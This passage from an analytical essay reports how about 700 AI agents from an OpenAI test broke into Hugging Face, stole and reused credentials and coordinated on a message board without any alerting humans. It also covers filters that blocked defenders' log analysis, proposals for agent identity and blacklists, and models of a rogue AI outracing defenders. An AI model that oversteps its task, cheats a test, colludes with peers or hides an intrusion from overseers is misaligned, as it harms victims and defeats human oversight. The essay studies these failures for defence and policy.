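About 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues also looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. The share rose quickly from about 20% after one agent showed the others a way in.

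Refusals were very rare. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that found malicious files another agent had uploaded to Hugging Face, worked out what they were for and decided not to take part at all. A second agent had a stolen key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It did not use the key because of the ethical risk, but it kept using its other stolen credentials.

Hugging Face's investigators noticed similar caution. Fortune (2026) reported that whenever the agents sent the company's cloud systems a destructive command, they used a setting that only simulates the result. The agents seem to have been much more reluctant to damage systems than to enter them without permission.

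In the clearest case of one agent stopping another, an agent had found email credentials on a hijacked server and considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It was unsure whether this was appropriate, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped it. But the vetoing agent was apparently willing to steal from a company, since its name on the board matches that of the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and made the first breach.

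No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered doing so and found between three and six, or less than half a percent. One of these agents reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another recognised a massive security breach but saw no user to notify. None of them looked for a way to report. Some agents instead reported their concerns to the offending agents on the message board, where one called for urgent containment after it saw a private key in some logs.

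These counts are approximate because the three investigators had too much material to read themselves and left most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Similarly, the models in Goel and colleagues' study gave higher marks to models that resembled them. But this bias would more likely lead GPT-5.6 Sol to exaggerate the agents' scruples than to overlook them, so the finding that objections were rare is probably sound.

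Some agents gave the others' behaviour as a reason to join. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Cheating spread in a very similar way in Vaid's experiments. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer, and 21 also mentioned helping their peers or the group.

### A group that enforced the wrong rules

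The agents had much of what a group needs to police itself. They assigned owners to shared projects and set up conventions for pausing or vetoing a plan. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered something the others had not wanted. At least 19 agents then began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them.

The agents also objected when somebody broke these rules. One agent had told the others to leave a shared file alone, then found that it had changed. The agent concluded that somebody reckless or malicious was responsible, and set out to restore the file and post a veto. But the system was far from perfect, and another agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

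But these rules protected the group's project, not the people it was harming. One agent reasoned that it was free to try some stolen cloud credentials because the board had not prohibited it. The Turkana's rules about raiding likewise don't protect the people they raid.

The second-order free-rider problem did not stop the agents either. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to free-ride on the others' work, and many shared discoveries that did not help with their own task. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. One agent tried something that others thought might crash it, and never reported back. The rest warned each other not to repeat the test.

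Recruiters for these experiments looked for agents that had little computing budget left. Many volunteers also believed that the imaginary scorer would disqualify them anyway. The group therefore gave dangerous jobs to the members with the least to lose, as Przepiorka and Diekmann's players did with punishment. But one agent with a very large budget left also agreed to end its run for the others' benefit, after doubting that it should and being urged by them to do it.

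Agents that cooperate this well might also cooperate against a rogue system, but these agents all stood to benefit from the same thing, a general way to cheat. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, which OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

If each of the 700 attacking agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none of them would do so was 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Since none did, either each agent's chance was well below 1%, or the agents were so alike that their silence was closer to one decision than to 700. They probably lacked the independence that Drexler's argument about conspiracies requires.

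The case is therefore strong evidence against relying on copies of a model to police each other, but much weaker evidence about what another company's agents would have done on the same board. Having a second model was not enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. However, Sol came from the same developer and was taking the same test with its filters off.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security systems' warnings and pick out the few that matter. A pattern across several of these warnings revealed the attack, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The models detected the attack, and people decided how to respond.

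The alert was apparently slow to reach those people. The agents first got data out of Hugging Face's systems early on Saturday, 11 July, and Hugging Face locked them out on Monday. It announced afterwards that a serious signal would now page a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which implies that this had not happened over the weekend. Such a delay removes most of the benefit of fast detection, because the agents had needed less than 13 hours to get from their first command on one machine to administrator-level control over several groups of machines.

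Hugging Face later traced 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That is about 160 an hour. Most of the actions failed, Fortune reported. Each failure set the agents back very little, and like Conficker's author, they needed only one attempt to succeed.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the attackers rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. Hugging Face therefore had to find everything the attackers had touched, because they could return through anything it missed.

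### Models that refused to help the defenders

To do that, Hugging Face had to review a log of more than 17,000 events, which would take one person about seven working weeks at one event a minute. The company first gave the job to leading models through their developers' online services.

The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing-based company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack in hours, work that would usually take days. Running the model in-house also meant that Hugging Face did not have to send the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider.

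Wijk and colleagues later ran into the same kind of filter while studying the incident from OpenAI's offices. OpenAI then gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filter.

This shared blind spot was unusual because it came from the providers' similar rules rather than from similar mistakes by the models. The filters did not block the attackers, because OpenAI had switched them off for the test. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

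The case shows the value of having a model that does not depend on the same few providers. Z.ai's model helped because Hugging Face could run it without a provider's filter, and the case does not show that the model was better at the job or that its training made the difference. An attacker can also run a model without a provider's filter, and before Hugging Face knew who was responsible, it thought the attacker might be using an unrestricted open-weight model. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

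A less drastic remedy is for providers to approve defenders in advance. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations access for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Advance approval would help a known company, but a small firm might not learn that it needed approval until after a break-in. Each provider would also decide which defenders could use its model.

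The refusals may not have changed the outcome much. Hugging Face describes them as an obstacle to analysing the log but does not say they let the agents stay in its systems longer.

### The lockout

Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the machines the agents had taken over. Hugging Face did not need anyone's permission, because the agents were in its own systems.

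Hugging Face did need help, because the agents were launching much of the attack from a program they had taken over on servers that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. On 13 July, Hugging Face asked Modal to lock the agents out there too. In *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, Modal stresses that nobody had breached its own platform. The customer had left the program open to anyone on the internet.

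Modal was a gatekeeper with good reason to cooperate, because the agents were abusing a real customer's account and were not paying Modal themselves. The response also required far less coordination than the fight against Conficker. If the agents had rented servers from a dozen firms under false names, Hugging Face would have had to convince each firm to drop a customer.

The agents did not retaliate. One noticed that some credentials no longer worked and decided to wait, another assumed that the service was overloaded, and a third posted on the message board that its access was gone. They had wanted Hugging Face's data only to pass a test, and did not treat losing it as an attack on themselves. A system trying to survive might have responded very differently.

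Hugging Face was also facing a much weaker opponent by then. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues identified 11 agents as the attack's main coordinators, and all of them were gone by early that day. The agents had not discussed any approaching deadline, so the investigators think some outside process killed them, but they do not know what it was. The shutdown was probably not an attempt to stop the attack, since OpenAI did not yet know there was one.

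The lockout still mattered, because the remaining agents were copying Hugging Face's private source code in the first hour of 13 July, according to OpenAI's timeline. But nobody found out whether Hugging Face could have expelled the whole group while its coordinators were finding new routes as fast as the defenders closed old ones.

The lockout also did not stop what agents were doing elsewhere. Hugging Face could protect itself, but it could not switch off an agent on OpenAI's computers. On 13 July, the agents regained administrator control of OpenAI's software store. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to take control again.

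### Nine days to find the owner

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the company knew that AI agents had carried it out but not which model they ran on or who owned them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, by its own account, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates the contact to the 16th.) OpenAI was asking as a customer, and neither company realised that the attacking agents were OpenAI's.

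On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. About five and a half hours later, its staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs. By then, 11 days had passed since agents reached the internet, according to the dates in OpenAI's technical report. Early press reports said OpenAI had taken a week to notice its escaped agent. OpenAI started the shutdown because of what agents were doing to its own systems, not because of Hugging Face's public disclosure. It had not yet linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion.

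OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July, partly by luck. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same online storage account.

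Hugging Face therefore had a clue that pointed to OpenAI. Its filters had even blocked some of the agents' earlier attempts to open accounts, because the attempts looked like bot traffic from an OpenAI server. But a server's name is weak evidence of who is responsible, since an attacker may have hijacked the server, as these agents had hijacked one at Modal. It became clear who was responsible only when Hugging Face and OpenAI compared their findings.

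Identifying the agents' owner took nine days from the break-in. Until then, Hugging Face could not ask the right company to switch the agents off. It could still exclude them, because it could cancel a stolen credential without knowing who was using it.

Even this depended on OpenAI, the agents' owner, investigating its own systems and admitting what it found. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of finding the evidence and told the public a day later. Someone who had sent the agents on purpose would have had a strong reason to keep quiet, and without an admission, Hugging Face's clues might never have been enough.

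### Who did the policing

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but neither company's account describes the authorities helping to stop it. Two private companies, Hugging Face and Modal, shut the agents out themselves. This was a simple form of decentralized sanctioning, in which each party controlled its own systems and had an interest in acting.

OpenAI could stop the agents altogether because they ran on computers it controlled, which made it a central authority within its own systems. It blocked all new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down work involving that family of research models, though it found and stopped one overlooked version on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. Other companies would find it much harder to stop a rogue system if no owner could shut it down.

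OpenAI has since tested whether AI monitoring could have given an earlier warning. It says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In early experiments, a separate model that reviews agents' actions also flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it checked. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and an offence is easier to catch when the testers already know it happened.

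Still, the 700 agents that joined in are a clear contrast. They often recognised the offence, but nobody had assigned them to report it or given them an obvious way to do so. This fits the sepsis experiment, where appointing a safety lead helped. An appointed watcher also needs somebody who will act on its warnings. OpenAI's staff had a warning on 27 June and let the test continue.

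## Proposals to identify AI agents and exclude offenders

OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If a rogue system paid for its own servers and had no owner able to switch it off, other companies would have to deny it the resources it needs or attack it. Proposals for denying it resources usually begin by giving AI agents lasting identities, so that a company can tell which agent it is refusing.

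### Agents that pay their own way

The computer scientist Dawn Song and three co-authors describe such systems in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A self-sovereign agent keeps itself running by acquiring and spending its own resources, without needing people to take part. It meets four criteria: it works without real-time supervision, covers its costs without a fixed sponsor, can move or copy itself between computers so that no single company can easily shut it down, and can change its methods when conditions change.

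Qu and colleagues expect agents to become harder to stop in stages. An agent that pays its own bills but runs on one company's servers is easy to stop, because the company can disable it by closing its account, however much money it has. It becomes hard to stop once it can start new copies faster than others can take them down.

No agent fully met the definition in April 2026, but some came part of the way. Truth Terminal, for example, is a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. On Spore.fun, agents issue their own digital tokens, pay for their own computing and produce offspring when their tokens are worth enough, according to Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*

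A self-sovereign agent isn't necessarily rogue, since it might support itself lawfully. In a 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball pointed out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were rogue but not self-sovereign. They never tried to copy themselves off OpenAI's computers. Ball considers self-sovereign agents inevitable, and some well-funded people have told him that they intend to release them.

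### Computing power as a point of exclusion

Conficker could run unnoticed on almost any Windows computer, but a leading language model needs expensive chips to run. A self-sovereign agent therefore has to keep buying or stealing computing power. Ball considers this need the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI. It also gives other parties leverage over an agent that feels no fear or shame, because the agent cannot pursue any goal without computing power.

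To survive, the agent must earn enough to cover its model, servers, other services, transaction fees and the redoing of failed work. Qu and colleagues mention one AI model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week, and an agent that made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. An agent with that income and that model, and no other expenses, would clear about $32 a week. If a fifth of its customers refused to pay, it would go broke. As in Greif's model of the Maghribi traders, exclusion would not have to be complete to work.

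However, an agent that stole $5,000 could run for about 30 weeks, or run 30 copies of itself for a week. Ball expects competition between agents to push the price of honest online work down until it barely covers their costs, and many of them to turn to crime as a result.

Such an agent depends on gatekeepers such as server firms and banks, and on a developer if it rents its model through an online service. It could avoid some of these gatekeepers by hijacking servers, but those servers would have to be powerful enough to run its model. The Hugging Face agents hijacked servers only to run their tools, while their models kept running at OpenAI.

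Agents can sometimes get money and computing power without going through the gatekeepers. Whoever holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money, and *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes agents that already hold their own keys. Some suppliers of models and servers accept cryptocurrency. Hu and Rong also describe markets such as Akash and io.net, where anyone can buy or sell computing power and software matches buyers with sellers. A compressed model with 27 billion parameters can run on a Mac Mini, where no server company can monitor it.

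These gaps are probably less useful to a system that needs the largest models, because fewer sellers have enough of the right chips. But smaller models keep improving, so this limit may matter less over time. Qu and colleagues conclude that control over server firms and platforms would affect how many self-sovereign agents exist but could not prevent them altogether.

### Ball's proposal

Ball wants every agent to have a unique identifier that it keeps for life, like an American's Social Security number. People who use agents would need identifiers as well. When an agent acts for somebody, Ball thinks everyone it deals with should be able to see that a person is accountable for it, and that the law should require this in many cases.

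Agents with no such person would have their own identifiers. If one committed crimes, it would go on a blacklist, legitimate businesses would stop dealing with it, and its assets would be frozen. Law-abiding agents could continue to trade, though Ball would make it hard for them to buy houses or operate bulldozers.

He also suggests a harsher option, blacklisting every self-sovereign copy of a model if some copies commit crimes. He expects AI agents to do most of the research at AI companies within a few years, and thinks this penalty would give them a reason to make future versions of themselves behave well.

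Ball opposes banning self-sovereign agents outright. He argues that a ban would shut honest agents out of legal work and push them towards crime, much as he thinks the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. This is a good argument against a ban, because an agent that is already excluded has little more to lose by breaking the rules. That is also a reason to let agents back in after minor offences, though Ball does not discuss readmission.

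### Brin's competing informers

The novelist and astrophysicist David Brin would rely on rivalry instead. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) summarises a proposal he published in *Wired*. The most powerful AI systems would become separate individuals and earn memory, processing power or other resources by exposing each other's faults. In his contribution to *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (Brin, Hanson and Godwin, 2024), he adds that people should demand identification from any AI that wants their business. He compares AI systems that inform on each other to lawyers, whom people already set against each other.

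Rewarding informers directly addresses the second-order free-rider problem, because they gain personally from reporting. A rival system might also notice offences that people would miss. But the same rewards would encourage false reports, as Ye and Steinhardt found when agents could remove their competitors. They would also make the best informers more powerful. To keep competition fair, Brin proposes letting systems that grow and behave well reproduce by splitting into smaller ones. Medieval Iceland could have benefited from such a rule to limit the power of its leading families, but somebody would have had to be strong enough to enforce it.

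A reader of Brin's blog objected that competitive games need rules and referees. Brin agreed, saying that this was his point, but did not say who the referees would be. He also accepts that some system will try to cheat, but replies that "there comes a point when you must trust your children" and hopes that more intelligent systems will see the benefits of fair competition. This hope gives people no protection if a system sees more benefit in cheating.

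### Infrastructure for many kinds of agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes tools that companies could adopt separately. One links an agent to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. Another lets an auditor certify facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An identifier for each running copy would point to this information and connect the copy to any helpers it creates, so an agent could not hide a harmful task by dividing it among them.

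Agents would also report harm they witnessed. These reports could be especially useful against an agent on a private computer, where no server firm or developer can watch it but the parties it deals with can. Websites could also give agents a separate entrance. If a harmful program began to spread between agents, a website could close that entrance without shutting out people.

The three proposals assign the work of policing differently.

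| Proposal | Who detects | Who judges | Who acts | Why they would bother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Not specified, but identifiers would help victims trace offenders | Whoever controls the blacklist | Businesses and holders of the agent's assets | Mostly unstated, though some checks would be compulsory |
| Brin | Rival AI systems | Referees he does not name | People who control computing power, and customers | Informers earn resources |
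| Chan and colleagues | Agents and people who file reports | Certifiers, platforms and courts | Websites, trading partners and courts | Less fraud, more trust and a way to recover losses |

Chan and colleagues give the best explanation of why a business would take part. A website that can identify its users is easier to trust and harder to defraud. But this mainly motivates a business to protect itself rather than strangers.

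### Identity schemes in 2026

Companies and researchers had designed parts of such a system by 2026. Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents from different companies communicate, gives each agent a "card" that describes it. By 2025 Google was working with several large companies on the protocol, according to Chan and colleagues. ERC-8004, designed for the Ethereum blockchain, ties an agent's identity to a wallet address. NANDA is a proposal for a registry and index of agents.

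Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that each of the three identifies a name, an address or a wallet but fails to confirm which model, instructions and memory are behind it. Operators write their own A2A cards, and the protocol is designed to hide how an agent works. On Ethereum, an operator can replace an agent and keep the old one's reputation.

Companies also need identifiers to keep track of their own agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats lasting identifiers for each running copy as a basic safeguard, and notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires companies to log what their agents do. Better records might have helped OpenAI recognise its own agents sooner in July, but Hugging Face could not have used them to look up an unknown attacker's owner unless OpenAI had shared them. After the attack, Ball judged that nobody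 was anywhere near building the system he had in mind.

### Stolen, rented and discarded identities

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who steals a trusted agent's identifier can act under that agent's name. The real agent's owner may then get the blame. An attacker can also hijack the agent itself by feeding it malicious instructions, and then even a perfect identifier points to the wrong culprit.

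A rogue system could also presumably hire somebody to pose as its responsible person. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. If the person hired faced a 10% chance of a $50,000 fine, they would want at least $5,000 to take the risk. But somebody with no money to lose, or in a country that would not enforce the fine, might accept much less.

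An offender's easiest trick is to abandon a damaged name and get a new one. Hu and colleagues cite a 2001 proof by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick that when new names are free, a community has to treat every newcomer badly or let cheats start afresh. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits would help. Suppose an agent can steal $1,000 under each new name and keep the money, but has a 25% chance of losing its deposit. A deposit above $4,000 would make the theft unprofitable on average. At $32 a week, however, the honest blogging agent would need 125 weeks to save that much. Deposits that deter thieves could therefore shut poor but honest agents out of legal work, which Ball wants to avoid.

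Hu and colleagues would also cryptographically tie each agent's identity to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. But an agent's memory changes whenever it works, so somebody has to decide which changes should trigger a reevaluation and reset. They describe this as an open problem.

They conclude that reputation cannot govern AI agents at all, partly because removing an offender is futile when an identical copy can replace it within seconds. The claim of futility is too strong for an agent that must pay its own expenses, because the copy also needs a server and money to rent it. But freezing the offender's assets works only if someone else holds them. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level, so businesses would have to refuse payments from it, and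 the offender could try to move the money to another wallet first.

### Businesses that profit from offenders

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect voluntary customer checks by server firms and other businesses to fail. Some businesses will knowingly serve offenders, and others will avoid looking closely because checks take effort and drive customers away. Voluntary checks also do nothing for a victim who never chose to deal with the agent, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle.

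Arbel and colleagues would require agents to act through a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. The agent would sign each transaction with a digital key, and the other party would check the key against a public registry. If the agent did harm, a court could take the company's property. A business that failed to check the key might share liability.

Such a rule could change a server firm's incentives considerably. Suppose the firm earns $10,000 from an unregistered agent that has a 5% chance of doing $1 million of damage. If the firm would have to pay for all that damage, its expected loss is $50,000, so it would do better to turn the agent away.

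But the rule works only where a court can reach the firm. Hu and Rong give the example of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. A court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison, but the service kept running on the Ethereum blockchain. An AI agent would probably be less durable because it needs far more computing power, but punishing its creator might not stop it either.

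### Excluding the wrong agents

A blacklist is reliable only if the reports and judgments behind it are reliable. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could flood a reporting system to distract investigators from real incidents, and suggest requiring informants to identify themselves. They leave open what an agent's owner could do about a mistaken certificate.

Certifiers can also fail. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not carry out the checks it claimed to. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. A seal that is easy to get is most useful to sites that customers would otherwise distrust.

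Blacklisting a whole model could exclude far more innocent agents. Suppose a model has a million self-sovereign copies, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of committing a serious crime in a year. About ten would offend, and a rule that blacklisted a model after a single crime would almost certainly exclude the other 999,990 as well. A second model with only 1,000 copies, each 100 times as likely to offend, would have a 37% chance of getting through the year without a crime, if the copies behave independently. The rule would therefore be more likely to exclude the safer model, because it has more copies.

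Ball says the threshold would need to be much higher than one crime. It should also be a rate rather than a total, or popular models will always reach it first. With that change, his idea has some merit. Copies of a model often behave alike, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, so the crimes of some can be good evidence about the rest.

### What happens to anonymity

If every agent can be traced to a person, people who use agents may be unable to act anonymously online. Chan and colleagues worry that this could endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and help attackers find valuable targets. A trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them only when a court or another authorised party needed them. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a credit card, which lets a shop check that payment is valid while the bank keeps the customer's details.

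Ball insists that people should still be able to speak anonymously. The holder of a social media account, for example, could prove that they are human without revealing who they are. He would not allow anonymous customers to rent large amounts of computing power or order synthetic DNA. This distinction is sensible because a rogue system needs servers much more than it needs a social media account. The intermediary would still hold a list of who owns which agents that a thief or a government could misuse.

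### Whether the registry is a central authority

A registry that only records names and verdicts gives businesses a shared source of judgments, and they can choose whether to act on them. It becomes a central authority if every bank and server firm must obey its blacklist. Arbel and colleagues openly accept such an authority. They would put the state or a body it designates at the root of the system, because they want the state to be able to govern AI agents.

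Ball doubts that the US government is competent enough to lead the work, or that Americans would trust a federal identification scheme. He thinks a new company or non-profit might do better, with government as a partner. But a privately owned registry would still be centralized if agents could not work without its approval. Whoever controlled it could exclude competitors' agents as well as those of criminals.

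Several registries could compete instead, with each business choosing which ones to trust, much as browser makers choose which certificate issuers to accept. A mistake by one registry would then do less damage, but an offender could look for a business that used a more lenient one. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise each other's registered agents if they meet minimum standards, but an agent could then register in the country with the weakest checks and trade in the others.

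## Whether a rogue system could outrun its opponents

A company can blacklist a rogue system only after somebody has identified it, and until then the system can keep doing harm. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who both received the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, disagree about whether well-behaved AI systems would stop a rogue system in time.

### LeCun's police and Bengio's objections

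*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 exchange in which LeCun said he expected engineers to build safeguards into powerful machines. If the safeguards failed, people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the bad one. He wrote that, given similar computing power, the second machine "will win every time" because specialised machines always beat general ones. He compared these defenders to police rather than soldiers, with authority over AI systems but not over people.

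A rogue system could choose between hacking, fraud and biological attack, so a defender that specialised in one of these might be useless against the others. Specialised programs do win at fixed tasks such as chess, but there the task is known in advance. The condition about computing power matters too, because a rogue system could steal more of it.

LeCun also compared the defender to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one program learns to make fakes and the discriminator learns to spot them. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning, the other program settles on a narrow range of fakes that exploits the discriminator's weaknesses. The defender would therefore have to keep learning as fast as its opponents.

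LeCun's co-author Tony Zador had made a similar proposal for "protector robots" at least as well armed as the robots they guarded against. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this "frankly terrifying". Bengio took Russell to mean that the protectors would have weapons and could be misaligned themselves.

LeCun is no more worried today. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion were "totally preventable" and that the companies had designed their test environments badly. He is probably right about the test environments. But his argument is a reason to improve prevention, and is little evidence of who would win after prevention failed.

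In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio gives his main reply to the argument that if everyone had a powerful AI system, the good systems would win because most people are good. He answers that a well-meaning owner does not guarantee a well-behaved system, and that a majority of good systems might still lose to "lethal first strikes". The rogue system could pick whichever kind of attack was hardest to defend against, and one successful attack might be enough.

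Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* adds that one malicious builder is enough to create a rogue system once the method is public. Suppose 1,000 groups can build a powerful system and each has a 0.1% chance a year of producing a dangerous rogue one. The chance of at least one rogue system that year is 63%, compared with 1% if only ten groups can build one. Wider access also creates about 999 good systems for each rogue one, but they help only if they can stop it in time.

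In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio agrees that many different safe systems of comparable intelligence should help to counter a rogue one. But his greatest worry is that somebody will discover a better training method and suddenly have a system far ahead of all the rest.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) proposes a group of non-profit laboratories in several democracies that would build safe AI to defend people against rogue AI. They would be independent of any government but mostly publicly funded. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them and set safety standards, and the laboratories' rules would forbid them from using AI to seek military or economic dominance.

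The laboratories would share their progress with each other but keep much of it from everyone else, so that an outside attacker could not study their defences. If one laboratory produced a rogue system, the others could oppose it with systems at least as capable.

This would remove some of the obstacles to joint action. Defending people would be the laboratories' job, so they would have less reason than ordinary companies to leave it to others. They also would not compete for customers.

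If laboratories develop defences together, a rogue system from one of them might already know those defences. If the laboratories also share too much of their training data and methods, their systems could have the same blind spots. Sharing warnings and repairs while training the systems separately would reduce this risk, but might leave some laboratories further behind.

The network would not be fully decentralized, because the umbrella organisation would set standards for every member. Bengio wants to avoid putting all the laboratories under one strong authority, but his proposal needs someone to enforce the ban on seeking dominance.

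Nobody has built the network. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal organisation with $40 million from philanthropic backers, which is developing AI to act as a guardrail for other systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

### Attack time, defence time and lag

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, offer a simple model of the race. They ask whether advanced AI will end in one dominant system or several, and assume that the systems want power and may attack each other. Their model depends on three lengths of time:

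- Attack time (AT) is how long a system needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long a system needs to plan and put in place a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is how far the follower is behind the leader.

An attack permanently disables a target that has no defence, and a finished defence stops every attack. If the leader attacks while the follower builds a defence, the attack succeeds when

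AT < LT + DT.

If the follower attacks while the leader builds a defence, the lag works against the attacker, and the attack succeeds only when

AT + LT < DT.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 40 and the follower is 15 days behind.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | Day 0 | Day 15 |
| Could attack | Day 30 | Day 45 |
| Could have a defence ready | Day 40 | Day 55 |

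A rogue leader strikes on day 30, 25 days before the follower's defence is ready, so it succeeds. A rogue follower can't strike until day 45, five days after the leader has finished its defence, so it fails. The same two systems can therefore produce opposite outcomes, depending on which one goes rogue.

With these numbers, even closing the gap entirely would not save the follower, because an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 40. LeCun argued in Seoul in October 2026 that no system will suddenly dominate because AI improves gradually in many fields, according to 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, a Korean news story. If he is right, the lag will be short, but a short lag protects the follower only if it can also build a defence faster than the leader can build an attack. A lag of under ten days could even make matters worse, because a rogue follower could then also defeat a leader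 that was only defending.

The follower in the example would survive if it cut its defence time below 15 days, or if people had started building its defence more than 25 days early. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest using AI to find and repair software flaws in advance, which would give defenders this kind of head start.

Nobody knows the real times, so the model can use probabilities instead. Suppose the three numbers above are averages, and the true values vary independently around them in bell curves, with standard deviations of 15 days for attack, 15 for defence and 10 for lag. Then LT + DT − AT has an average of 25 days and a standard deviation of about 23, and the leader's attack succeeds about 86% of the time. If defence took an average of 10 days, the attack would succeed about 42% of the time.

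The model probably exaggerates how decisive a single attack would be, because real attacks often disable only some of a target's computers, and real defences stop some attacks but not others. The model also leaves out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this choice by arguing that the leader could always break any promise it made and attack later.

### What several defenders change

To gain complete control, a leading rogue system has to defeat every opponent, including the first to finish its defence. Suppose its attack is ready on day 30, and five opponents working separately would finish their defences on days 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65. The rogue system disables the four with unfinished defences but cannot defeat the one that was ready on day 25.

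If the opponents share their work, they can all use the defence that the fastest of them develops. If copying it to the others takes two days, everyone is safe by day 27 and the attack fails completely. If copying takes six days, four opponents still fall. A day or two spent checking whether a warning is genuine could therefore decide the outcome, as it could when country registries had to block Conficker's daily lists of domain names.

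Sharing a defence saves the slower opponents. It does not affect whether at least one survives, because the fastest would have survived anyway. Saving the slower ones matters a great deal if the rogue system can do irreparable harm by defeating only one opponent, such as a company that controls dangerous biological materials. In that case, without sharing, everyone's exposure depends on the slowest opponent. But if the shared defence has a flaw, an attacker that finds it can defeat all five.

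More opponents may slow the attack down too. If the rogue system had to prepare five separate attacks and split its effort equally, each would take 150 days instead of 30, and all five opponents would be ready long before that. Extra opponents would not help if they all ran the same software, since one attack would work on all of them. The rogue system could also concentrate on one opponent at a time, which Lanchester's laws suggest is the best way to fight a group.

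Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with several powerful systems than with one. If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent systems is aligned. But one aligned system out of ten might not be able to protect anybody, and systems that share their developers' mistakes could all turn out misaligned together. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that people could become casualties in a long conflict between AI systems, and that more AI projects would make it harder to prevent or detect a dangerous one.

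### When a rogue leader would hold back

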